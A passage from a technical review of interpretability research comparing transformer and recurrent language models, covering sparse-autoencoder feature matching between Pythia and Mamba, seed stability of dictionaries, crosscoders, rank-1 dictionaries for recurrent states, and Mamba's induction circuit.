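The averages of 0.74 and 0.76 mentioned earlier come from OpenWebText, which the preprint used for its main result. On that text, more than 30 percent of Pythia's features scored over 0.95.

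In every row, Mamba's match to Pythia scores 0.02 to 0.05 lower than a second Pythia's does. Switching from SlimPajama to OpenWebText raises the Mamba score by 0.06, so the choice of text affects the average more than the change of architecture does. A score from one study therefore can't be fairly compared with a seed baseline from another.

The SAEs themselves account for most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1. In the main result, two sets of SAEs trained on the same model score 0.19 below that. Changing the model's seed lowers the score by another 0.08, and changing the architecture by another 0.04. This breakdown is rough because the effects may not simply add, but it suggests that architecture has the smallest effect of the three.

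The seed baseline comes from a single additional Pythia. With nearly 300,000 features, each average is precise for its pair of models, but another seed might give a somewhat different average. If the scores of Pythia pairs typically varied by 0.03, a gap of 0.04 would be hard to attribute to architecture. A second Mamba would also help, because nobody can tell from these figures whether two Mambas resemble each other more than two Pythias do.

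Matched features also tend to lie at a similar relative depth. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, and the best match for a feature in layer $l$ of Pythia is most often near layer $2l$ of Mamba, as expected if both models build up their representations in the same order. In the other direction, Mamba's early layers match slightly earlier Pythia layers than relative depth would predict. Its first five layers tend to match Pythia's first two, rather than two and a half, and its first seven tend to match Pythia's first three, rather than three and a half. Wang and colleagues conclude that simple features dominate a larger share of Mamba's layers than of Pythia's.

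Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with RWKV-169M in place of Mamba and got similar results, with slightly lower scores. They suggest that SAE training might explain the difference, and they do not claim that Mamba resembles a transformer more than RWKV does. They also found consistent behaviour in versions of Pythia and Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters.

### Why simple features match best

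The closest matches are mostly features for a single token, such as a certain word, prefix, digit or punctuation mark. A feature for the token "(" applies to exactly the same tokens in both models. It is also likely to activate with nearly the same strength each time, because little about the token changes between occurrences.

Complex features can differ more between models. Suppose the Pythia feature in the example above had a partner that was active on the same two occurrences of "in", but with strengths of 1 and 4 instead of 4 and 1. The two features would look identical if compared only by which tokens activate them, but their correlation would be 0.35. Wang and colleagues saw this in pairs they inspected by hand. Most complex features scored between 0.3 and 0.8, because the features in each pair responded to the same theme but most strongly to different instances of it.

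Four printed pairs illustrate the range of correlations. In the pair with the highest correlation (0.83), both features respond to the phrase "more or less". In the next pair (0.68), the Pythia feature responds to "in" before a location, and the Mamba feature responds to "in" before a location or a time. The third pair (0.36) matches a feature for kinds of intellectual works, such as treatises and biographies, with one for long words related to books, videos and events. In the last pair (0.30), both features relate to being, but one responds to a state of being in general and the other to "was" together with a neighbouring pronoun or verb.

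To check the trend on a larger scale, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of features from 1 to 4, using the ten passages that activated each one most. Simpler features had higher matching scores, both between seeds and between architectures. GPT-4o also judged whether each feature had a consistent theme. Those without one mostly had matching scores below 0.2, which is about the level found with random SAEs and means that a feature effectively has no match.

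Complexity lowers the scores in both comparisons, so Wang and colleagues subtract each Pythia feature's score in the second Pythia from its score in Mamba and treat the difference as the effect of architecture. The difference lies between −0.23 and 0.07 for 90 percent of the features. For more than 60 percent, it is within 0.05 of zero, and they count these features as consistently present in both architectures.

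The subtraction is useful, but a difference near zero can mean either that all three models have the feature or that the other two both lack it. A feature with scores of 0.97 and 0.98 is present in all three, while one with scores of 0.20 and 0.21 has no match in the other two, as far as the method can detect, yet both count as consistent because the difference is the same. If some of the consistent features have no match in either model, the share that survives the change of architecture is lower than 60 percent. Reporting the difference only for features that have a good match in the second Pythia would help.

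At the other end of the range, some features have match scores up to 0.23 lower in Mamba than in the second Pythia. These features may represent concepts that Mamba lacks. But Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture, because a low score might mean either that the concept is missing or that the matched features share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples.

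### Whether Mamba had an advantage

The comparison with the seed baseline slightly favors Mamba. For each Pythia feature, the search covers 589,824 candidates in Mamba but only 294,912 in the second Pythia, and the best match from a larger pool tends to be better.

A larger pool gives only a tiny advantage for chance matches. If chance correlations follow a bell curve, the expected maximum of $n$ of them grows roughly like $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. Doubling the pool from 294,912 raises this maximum by less than 3 percent, so a random baseline of 0.2 would rise by about 0.005.

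Extra layers can raise the correlations of real matches, because a concept can remain in the residual stream for many layers and each layer's SAE has its own chance of learning a clean feature for it. As an invented example, suppose an SAE has a 60 percent chance of learning a feature that correlates at 0.9 with the Pythia feature, and that its best match otherwise correlates at 0.4. The average best correlation is then 0.70 with one SAE. With two independent SAEs, the chance of at least one good match is 84 percent and the average best correlation is 0.82. Neighbouring layers are not independent, but in principle the second set of 12 layers could hide a considerable difference between the architectures.

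When Wang and colleagues doubled the size of every dictionary, the Mamba score rose by 0.02 and the seed baseline by less than 0.01, while the score for two sets of SAEs fell slightly. A larger pool of candidates therefore doesn't automatically produce much higher scores. However, larger dictionaries also contain more Pythia features to match, and often more specialised ones, which may have lowered the averages.

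They also ran the search in the other direction, looking for the best Pythia partner of each Mamba feature. Although this halves the number of candidates, the average score rose from 0.68 to 0.74, above the seed baseline. They attribute the rise to Mamba's larger proportion of simple features, which match well. The result shows that high scores don't require Mamba's larger pool of candidates, but we can't tell from it how much the larger pool helps, because reversing the search changes both the features being matched and the candidates.

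A fairer test would keep the Pythia features and search only every second Mamba layer, so that both pools are the same size. If the advantage of the larger pool were 0.02, about the change produced by doubling the dictionaries, the gap due to architecture in the main result would be 0.06 instead of 0.04, still smaller than the effect of changing the model's seed.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

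Matching features also assumes that an SAE finds roughly the same features each time it is trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and varying only their random initial weights. The SAEs' vectors therefore share coordinates, and researchers can compare them directly, which is impossible between Pythia and Mamba.

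Each SAE feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which is its dictionary entry. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, two SAEs for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their features. Two larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries each, shared 30 percent.

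Training more SAEs reduces the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these features still make sense to a human reader. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the nearest feature in another SAE responds to a few characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

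These results seem to conflict with the average correlation of 0.81 between two sets of SAEs on the same Pythia because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues searched every layer, allowed several features to share a partner and averaged the correlations, while Paulo and Belrose required a one-to-one match within a single layer and counted only the features above a threshold. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with a sparsity penalty, the kind behind most of the results on Mamba, agree more between seeds than those that keep only the $k$ largest strengths. This fits the last row of the table above, where the score for two sets of SAEs drops to 0.73 with the second type.

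The amount of training data also has a large effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, only 2 percent of the features strictly matched the reference, and with 50 million tokens, 29 percent did. Yet the SAEs trained on less data often reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as the reference. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same features. If one model's SAEs need more data than the other's to learn consistent features, a comparison of the two models could show a difference that isn't due to architecture.

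This instability makes two models look less alike, so it can't explain the high scores between Pythia and Mamba. But it weakens any claim that a concept is missing from one of them. If a Pythia feature has no match in Mamba, another SAE for Mamba might have found one. Researchers would need several SAEs per model before calling a feature specific to an architecture.

Features that fail to recur may not be just noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs, again at a cosine of 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of them. Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few lay in between.

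The unstable features were active less often and usually responded to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words. Removing them did little harm. Even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for their lower frequency, the reconstruction worsened much less than when they removed the stable ones. But the unstable features of different runs lay in largely the same subspace, a region with fewer dimensions than the full space. Their directions within it differed, much as different pairs of axes can be drawn on the same sheet of paper.

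If the same happens across architectures, pairing features one by one will miss some of what the models share. For instance, Pythia and Mamba could both have a subspace for word fragments even if no feature in one closely matches a feature in the other.

Wang and colleagues also point out that SAEs capture only some of the features in either model, and that the rare or subtle ones they miss may be those that differ. The average score therefore describes only the parts of Pythia's residual stream that its SAEs can isolate, which may be the easiest to match.

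### Comparing whole feature spaces

Another approach compares how features are arranged relative to one another in each model, which can be similar even if the individual directions differ. For example, the features for January and February might lie close together in both models, with the feature for anger far from both. *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that the rotation relating two transformers of identical design, trained separately on the same task, looks like one picked at random. A useful measure of arrangement should therefore give the same result after any rotation.

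Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used two such measures. They first paired features by correlated activity, much as Wang and colleagues did, and then put the decoder vectors of the paired features into two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one pair per row. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two features within each model,

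$$D_{ij}(X) = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

and asks whether pairs of features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. If the distances among three features are 1, 4 and 5 in one model and 3, 7 and 8 in the other, their ranks agree and the score is 1. The second measure, SVCCA, discards directions in which the features vary little, then looks for weighted sums of the columns of $X$ that correlate with weighted sums of the columns of $Y$. It is more lenient, since it also allows for stretching, which changes distances.

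Lan and colleagues compared middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and found an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same features at random. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with less than 0.001 for random pairing. The two feature spaces are therefore clearly arranged in related ways, but their relative distances agree much less than the SVCCA score alone would suggest. Middle layers generally matched best, and the first layer of each model matched nothing.

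They also compared groups of features that share a theme. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 emotion features had an SVCCA score of 0.83, and 228 time features had a score of 0.59. But small groups score higher by chance. Random pairing gave 0.15 for the emotion features and 0.05 for the time features. Between two Gemma models, 21 country features scored 0.39, which was not significantly better than the 0.17 from random pairing.

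These scores cover a selected part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that mainly responded to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, and kept only pairs whose strongest examples had a keyword in common. They also removed features that shared a partner. About 20 percent of the pairs typically remained. This selection is reasonable for testing whether similar features have similar arrangements, but the result doesn't apply to the other 80 percent. Beating random pairing is also a much weaker test than comparison with a seed baseline. It shows only that the arrangements are related, not that they are as similar as those of two copies of one model trained from different seeds.

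The study used only transformers, but the same procedure should work on the features from Pythia and Mamba, since it needs only correlated activity and decoder vectors. It could test whether the two models arrange their features for months or emotions similarly, which correlating individual features doesn't show.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids the pairing step by learning a single dictionary for both models. It reads the activity of models A and B on the same text, computes one set of strengths $f_i$, and uses it to rebuild both vectors:

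$$\hat x^A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat x^B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B$$

Each feature has one decoder vector per model, and the two can have different directions and even different numbers of entries. Their lengths indicate whether a feature belongs to both models. The usual measure is

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

which is 0.5 for a feature that contributes equally to both, near 1 for one that only A uses and near 0 for one that only B uses.

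However, training favours shared features. A crosscoder can activate only a limited number of features at a time, and a feature that helps reconstruct both models' vectors reduces the error more than a feature that helps with only one. Concepts unique to one model may therefore be absorbed into shared features or be missing from the dictionary.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter this by dividing the dictionary in advance into shared features, features that read and reconstruct only model A's activations, and features that do the same only for model B. On artificial data with known concepts, this version recovered more of the concepts unique to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it produced more false positives.

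They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, reserving 5 percent of the dictionary for features exclusive to one model. To test the shared part, they took a steering vector that makes Llama sycophantic and found the shared features most similar to it. A weighted sum of the corresponding Qwen vectors made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way. This shows that the matched directions have similar effects on the two models' output, beyond being correlated in their activity.

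One feature exclusive to Qwen controls alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions, and one exclusive to Llama controls assertions of American superiority. Jiralerspong and Bricken also compared GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and found a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. To check that such features are exclusive, they translated each one into the other model with a separately trained linear map. Steering with the translated vectors did not reproduce the original effects.

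Researchers choose the size of the exclusive part before training, so it doesn't measure how much two models differ. Most exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and the results also varied with the random seed. The Communist Party feature appeared in every run, but the one for American superiority did not. Jiralerspong and Bricken also caution that "exclusive" refers to a representation, not a concept. Llama may have learned the Communist Party's positions without having a direction that works like Qwen's.

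In a smaller study, *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer models on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories, then trained a crosscoder to compare them. One model was dense, so it used all its weights for every token. The other was a mixture of experts, which has several alternative MLPs in each layer and sends each token to only a few of them. The crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, plus 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts.

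The counts depend heavily on the choice of cut-off. Chaudhari and colleagues used a variant of the ratio above, and their cut-off assigns a feature only to the dense model even if its vector in the other model is up to 60 percent as long. They found no gaps in the distribution that would justify one cut-off over another.

They also argue that a standard crosscoder overestimates how much the models share, because many of its supposedly shared features had nearly perpendicular decoder vectors. The crosscoder may well favour shared features, as its training objective suggests, but the angle between the vectors is not evidence of it. Two models trained separately have unrelated coordinates, so one would expect perpendicular vectors even if a feature, such as one for "(", had the same role in both. To correct the supposed error, they forced a set of shared features to have the same vector in both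 models, which may have made truly shared concepts harder to represent.

In all these cases, the architectures are variants of the transformer. No published crosscoder appears to have paired a recurrent language model with a transformer, although the equations allow it. Pythia and Mamba would be an easy pair to start with, because they share a tokenizer and the texts would not need to be aligned. Such a crosscoder might still split one concept into two features, as Wang and colleagues warn, if the models respond most strongly to different instances of it. Training a second crosscoder on two Pythias with different seeds would show how many features seem exclusive to one model even when the architecture is the same.

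## Concepts written into the recurrent state

Wang and colleagues matched features between Pythia and Mamba in the residual stream, which captures a transformer's memory better than Mamba's. An attention layer stores a key and a value for each earlier token. Both are computed from that token's residual vector, so an SAE could already have extracted any information they contain from that vector. In a recurrent layer, no single residual vector shows how much of an earlier token's contribution to the state remains.

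Wang and Reid compared recurrent states with residual streams using lists of 80 words. Over the last quarter of each list, they counted how many earlier words ranked among a lens's top five predictions in at least one layer. The recurrent states of Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 yielded 7.5, 6.7 and 5.9 words on average, while their residual streams yielded one word or less. The lens found only 3.1 words in Mamba-2 when it covered 23 layers instead of 63, so these counts don't measure the models' full memory.

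Adding the state to the residual readout improved the recovery of intermediate concepts on at least five of six tasks in every Mamba model. The number of improved tasks overstates the benefit, because in Mamba-2 even a state with scrambled coordinates improved four of the six scores. The sizes of the gains are better evidence. On two-step questions, the real state raised the score from 0.48 to 0.68, while the scrambled one lowered it to 0.43.

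### How a Gated DeltaNet layer writes and reads

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, define the update and readout of Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen's hybrids, as

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The layer computes a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$ from the current token, along with two numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate $\alpha_t$ shrinks everything in the state $S_{t-1}$. The write strength $\beta_t$ sets how much of the old value stored under $k_t$ the layer erases and how much of the new value it adds. The matrix $v_t k_t^\top$ has rank 1, meaning every column is a multiple of $v_t$.

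Suppose that keys and values have two dimensions. The state holds Anna's home under the key (1, 0), with the value (4, 4) for Rome, and Ben's home under the key (0, 1), with the value (5, 0) for Lima. The text then mentions that Anna has moved to Oslo, whose value is (0, 8). With $\alpha_t = 0.8$ and $\beta_t = 0.75$, the new state is

$$S_t = 0.8\begin{pmatrix}4&5\\4&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + 0.75\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\8&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.8&4\\6.8&0\end{pmatrix}$$

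A later token that looks up Anna's home with the query (1, 0) reads (0.8, 6.8), which is mostly Oslo with a trace of Rome. The query (0, 1) reads (4, 0), which is still Lima for Ben, but with a smaller magnitude. A query between the two keys, such as (0.6, 0.8), reads (3.68, 4.08), a blend of Oslo and Lima that happens to resemble Rome, although neither Anna nor Ben now lives there.

In two dimensions, only two keys can be at right angles, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. A head with 128-dimensional keys can have at most 128 keys at right angles to one another. Yang and colleagues point out that "memory collisions" become inevitable in longer sequences, and the forget gate helps by clearing old content.

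### Dictionary entries shaped like a write

An ordinary SAE entry has the wrong shape to replace a write, which is a 128 by 128 matrix in each head of Qwen3.5-0.8B. A researcher could flatten the state into a list of 16,384 numbers and train an ordinary SAE on it, but an entry folded back into a matrix could have any rank up to 128 and mix many writes.

WriteSAE, which Young introduced in May 2026, restricts every entry to a rank-1 matrix $u_i w_i^\top$. In the orientation used here, $u_i$ plays the part of a value and $w_i$ that of a key, so an entry needs only 256 numbers. Training approximates the state, minus its average $M$, as a sum of 32 entries:

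$$S_t - M \approx \sum_i f_i\, u_i w_i^\top$$

The dictionary therefore learns from accumulated states, and whether an entry can stand in for an individual write is a separate question. Young tested this by taking the most active entry at a token, removing the model's own write and inserting the entry at its current strength:

$$S_t \;\to\; S_t - \beta_t v_t k_t^\top + f_i\, u_i w_i^\top$$

The model then continued as usual. Young compared its next-token probabilities with the original ones using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. One control run only deleted the write, and another inserted a random rank-1 matrix with the same coefficient.

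Young trained the dictionaries, with 2,048 entries each, on 5,000 web passages, and ran the main test on one head in each of three layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The table gives the median divergences:

| Layer | Positions | Learned entry | Deletion | Random entry | Learned entry closer than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
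| 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

Overall, the learned entry came closer to the original output than deletion did at 92.4 percent of 4,851 positions. The layer 9 positions came from a pool of only eight entries, but a wider test with 87 entries from the same head averaged 89.8 percent. The average across the 15 heads in that layer with active entries was 89.3 percent.

Being closer than deletion is a weak test, however. The entry reduced the median divergence by almost two thirds in layer 9, but by less than a third in layers 1 and 17. The absolute sizes of the divergences are also hard to reconcile with another of Young's results, in which deleting every write at which a well-aligned entry was active, in the same head of layer 9, raised the prediction loss by only 0.005 bits per token. If single deletions typically shifted the output as much as the table indicates, one would expect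 a much larger increase unless such writes were very rare. The ranking of the three conditions is therefore more trustworthy than the sizes of the divergences.

Some entries correspond to recognisable concepts. One is active at punctuation next to the numerals in a list, and another on pieces of newly introduced proper nouns. In Qwen3.5-4B, strengthening entries associated with sentence boundaries cut line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, while strengthening random entries did not reduce them. A similar attempt with entries for proper nouns in another layer had no effect.

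Young also derived how adding an entry at token $t_0$ should change a later token's score. If a share $G$ of the addition survives until token $t$, the layer reads out $G\,u_i (w_i \cdot q_t)$, so the logit of a candidate word should change by about

$$\Delta \approx G\,(w_i \cdot q_t)(u_i \cdot e)$$

where $e$ is the word's vector in the output matrix. The effect is large only if the entry has survived, the later query matches its key and its value points towards the word.

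The formula fitted the measured changes with a median $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. The main text says the formula has no fitted parameters, but the appendix describes fitting $G$ separately for each combination of prompt, entry and word, which makes the good fit much less impressive. When Young used the formula to choose new directions, it predicted the sign of the change in 84.6 percent of 2,000 trials, but the predicted and measured sizes of the change had a correlation of only 0.16.

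### Where the replacement test fails

The test also worked in Mamba-2-370M, where the entry beat deletion at 88.1 percent of positions, but it failed in three other models. The last column below gives the median cosine between the model's own writes and the better-aligned entries:

| Model | Positions | Entry closer than deletion | Cosine with the model's writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4,851 | 92.4% | 0.26 (layer 9) |
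| Mamba-2-370M | 2,500 | 88.1% | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 600 | 48% | 0.15 |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | 395 | 48.3% | 0.997 |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | 6,591 | 45.3% | 0.18 |

In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen, the dictionary reconstructed the state with a lower error than in the smaller model, yet its entries did no better than chance as replacements. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond K/V Caches*, found a similar mismatch when they translated states from Qwen3.5-4B to the 27-billion-parameter version. One correction cut the relative reconstruction error from 1.01 to 0.28, but the larger model's predictions moved slightly further from those it made with its own state. Evidently, a small error in some directions of the state can affect predictions more than a large error in others.

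DeltaNet shows why a dictionary learned from states may miss individual writes. DeltaNet has no forget gate, so old writes never fade through general decay, and a single rank-1 pattern accounts for 98 percent of the variance in the state Young examined. The best-aligned dictionary entries match the average direction of the writes almost perfectly. But the state depends on all the writes so far, so an entry learned from it needn't match what the current token adds.

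Young concludes that the fit depends on the model's write rule, since alignment is strongest in Gated DeltaNet, weaker in RWKV-7 and weakest in Mamba-2. But Mamba-2 has the second-best replacement result despite having the weakest alignment, and alignment didn't predict which of its individual entries worked. The classification of the write rules is also open to question. Young treats Mamba-2's update as diagonal, whereas Yang and colleagues write it as $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$, with the same rank-1 addition as Gated DeltaNet but no targeted erasure. The results do show that success in one recurrent model, or at one size, doesn't guarantee success in another.

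WriteSAE's special dictionary may not always be necessary. Young also trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened state and inserted the best rank-1 approximation of its reconstruction. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, this worked as well as WriteSAE, at 91.4 percent against 91.3 percent. In Mamba-2, it did worse, at 76.3 percent against 82.9 percent on the same positions.

As with ordinary SAEs, individual entries are weak evidence for claims about concepts. In the main head of layer 9, only 316 of the 2,048 entries were active on the validation data, and less than 1 percent of specific entries recurred in a dictionary trained from another seed. Counting an entry as recurring required a cosine similarity of 0.9, which is stricter than the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used, so this rate isn't comparable with theirs.

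### What other methods find in the state

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) tested which words a Mamba model's state retains by training a second Mamba to reconstruct texts from that state. With a 130-million-parameter model, the overlap between original and reconstruction was 98.6 out of 100 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256. In news texts of 256 tokens, the reconstructions omitted 50.8 percent of the numbers, a larger share than for any other part of speech. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, they omitted 22.7 percent of the numbers.

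Hossain and colleagues interpret the omissions as forgetting. However, the decoder started as a trained language model, so it can fill in a predictable word that the state has lost, but not an arbitrary number. Part of the gap between numbers and other words may therefore reflect how easy each is to guess.

A state can also look meaningless until it is read in the right coordinates. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) trained models to recall values paired with keys. The raw state showed no clear pattern, but projecting it onto the vocabulary revealed a table of the stored pairs. The short convolution had shifted the keys by one token, which aligned each key with its value. This is similar to the shift that Wang and colleagues saw in Mamba's induction circuit. Simpler summaries of the state matrix, such as its rank, are harder to connect with concepts. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive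 Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) reports that, beyond 32 tokens, RWKV-7's states have a lower effective rank than those of its predecessors. The lower rank could mean that the states hold less information or that they compress it better.

In hybrid models, attention and recurrence do different jobs. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had read a context and then kept only the attention layers' stored keys and values or only the recurrent layers' memory. With only the keys and values, Qwen3.5-4B looked up 89 percent of the entries in a small dictionary but followed an instruction about the answer's language 1 percent of the time. With only the recurrent memory, it looked up none and followed the instruction 70 percent of the time.

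Removing half of a model's memory is an unnatural intervention, so the researchers also combined the keys and values from one context with the recurrent memory from another. Qwen3.5-4B then always gave the first context's dictionary value in the second context's language. Falcon-H1-34B did so in about 72 percent of cases, which suggests a less clean division between the two kinds of memory.

The recurrent memory alone also produced false memories. After a list containing "bed", "pillow" and "dream", Qwen3.5-4B was asked whether the list had included "sleep". Across 100 such lists per run, it wrongly answered yes 87 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for unrelated words. A chunk or probe could therefore detect "sleep" in the recurrent state even though the model had never read the word.

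### Fitting the method to the memory

| Network | What a token leaves behind | What a researcher can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | A separate key and value in each attention head | One token's key and value, at any later time |
| Gated DeltaNet layer | A rank-1 addition to a shared matrix | One write as it happens, or the state as a whole |
| Small recurrent network | A change to the hidden state | The hidden state, which is also the basis of the output |

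Without its gates and erasure, a Gated DeltaNet layer would read out $\sum_{j \le t} v_j (k_j \cdot q_t)$. Attention computes a similar sum, but passes the products $k_j \cdot q_t$ through a softmax. The main difference for interpretability is that a transformer keeps every $k_j$ and $v_j$, so a researcher can later remove one token's contribution to a head, while the recurrent layer keeps only the accumulated matrix. In a small recurrent network, even a single write is hard to define, because the new input and the old state usually pass through a nonlinear function together.

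An SAE for the residual stream can run almost unchanged on Pythia and Mamba, but a method that works on their memory must take a different form in each. The same problem arises when one model takes over another's conversation. In *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026) translated the attention layers' memory with linear maps applied token by token. A recurrent state has no entries for individual tokens, so they copied the whole state matrix $S$ and corrected it to $ASB$, where $A$ and $B$ are learned matrices. If the source model had no recurrent state, they built one by running the target model's recurrence on predicted inputs.

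Afendulev and colleagues found that most public implementations of hybrid layers silently ignore a restored recurrent state if the next input contains several tokens. The experiment appears to run correctly, so an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the state carries no information. To check each model, they compared its output from the restored state with its output from a state of zeros. In one model, the two outputs were identical until the researchers fed in the tokens one at a time.

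Young's replacement test does not cover attention, but a similar test could. A researcher could replace one token's key and value in a single head with a learned pair, then compare the result with hiding the token from that head and with inserting a random pair. Running the recurrent and attention tests on the same text would show whether their learned entries are active on the same tokens and change the output in similar ways, even though the two memories have different shapes.

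## When the same task is solved by different computations

Two features that are active on the same tokens can still feed into different computations, so matching features doesn't show that two networks work alike. To test whether they do, researchers need a task simple enough to trace from input to answer. Wang and colleagues, who had matched features between Pythia and Mamba, chose induction and concluded that Mamba uses the same algorithm as transformers. Experiments on a similar task a year later seemed to contradict that conclusion.

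### Tracing induction

In induction, a network reads A B … A and predicts B. The pair can be arbitrary, such as "fig 7", so the network has to take the answer from the text rather than from its training. To find which parts of the network carry the answer, researchers use activation patching, which copies single activity vectors between runs. Sharma and colleagues used this method to locate facts in Mamba. Suppose the clean run reads "fig 7 … fig" and the corrupted run reads "fig 2 … fig". If copying a vector from the corrupted run into the clean one sharply lowers the score for 7, the network needed the information in that vector. Copying a vector from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether that vector alone is enough to restore the right answer. Path patching refines the method by letting the change spread only along connections the researcher chooses.

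In the transformer's two-head circuit, described earlier, the first head adds the identity of the previous token, so that the residual vector at B becomes roughly

$$r_B \approx e_B + W_O W_V\, e_A$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the vectors for the two tokens. When A appears again, the second head compares it with every earlier token. Its score for B includes the term

$$(W_Q\, e_A) \cdot (W_K W_O W_V\, e_A)$$

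where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices with which the second head computes queries and keys. Training makes this term large when the two As are the same token, so the head attends to B and copies it to the output. A single attention layer can't do this, because its key for B would carry no information about the token before B.

### One token late in Mamba

Wang and colleagues used path patching on Mamba-130M, with 128 random sequences for each condition and gaps of 8 to 128 tokens between the two As. The table gives the range of average changes in the logit of B across these gaps:

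| What they replaced | Change in the logit of B |
|---|---|
| Recurrent state of layer 17 | −8.1 to −10.2 |
| Recurrent state of layer 20 | −0.7 to −2.0 |
| Layer 17, after the convolution, at B | About 0 |
| Layer 17, after the convolution, one token after B | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Layer 17, before the convolution, at B | −9.1 to −15.2 |
| Layer 17, before the convolution, at A (from a prompt with a different A) | −8.3 to −11.4 |

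If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 9 cuts the odds of a token by a factor of about 8,000. Layer 17 is therefore decisive. Before the recurrence, each layer's short convolution mixes the current token with the three before it. For each entry of the vector,

$$c_t = \mathrm{SiLU}(k_0 x_t + k_1 x_{t-1} + k_2 x_{t-2} + k_3 x_{t-3})$$

where the $k$s are learned weights and SiLU is a smooth function that suppresses negative values. One token after B, this window contains both B and A. The convolution merges them there, and the layer writes the pair into its recurrent state one token late. When A returns, the layer looks up the pair in its state.

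Wang and colleagues conclude that the two architectures implement the same algorithm, because both combine a token with its predecessor, store the result and retrieve it when the predecessor recurs. Mamba's convolution combines the two tokens, as the first head does in the transformer. The delay isn't necessary, because the convolution's window at B already contains both A and B. Wang and colleagues don't know why Mamba has it.

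These results are better evidence of where the information travels than of how much each part contributes. With a gap of 32 tokens, replacing one input to the state lowered the logit by 16.8, while replacing the whole state lowered it by only 8.7. This may be partly because the two conditions used different random sequences. The published measurements cover only Mamba, which is compared with the circuit known from earlier work on transformers, not with equivalent measurements on Pythia.

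Mohan and colleagues report that Mamba needs longer contexts than transformers before induction emerges. However, they measured induction by how similar the recurrent states are at matching positions in a repeated sequence, and states can be similar simply because the same tokens came just before.

### The same delay with names

The delay also appears in a task with more steps. A prompt introduces three friends, such as Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and ends partway through a sentence like "Lauren and Isaac gave a present to". The next word should be "Lucas", the only name that has appeared just once. Researchers first traced this task, called indirect object identification, in the transformer GPT-2 small. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied it in Mamba-370M, which answers about 96 percent of such prompts correctly.

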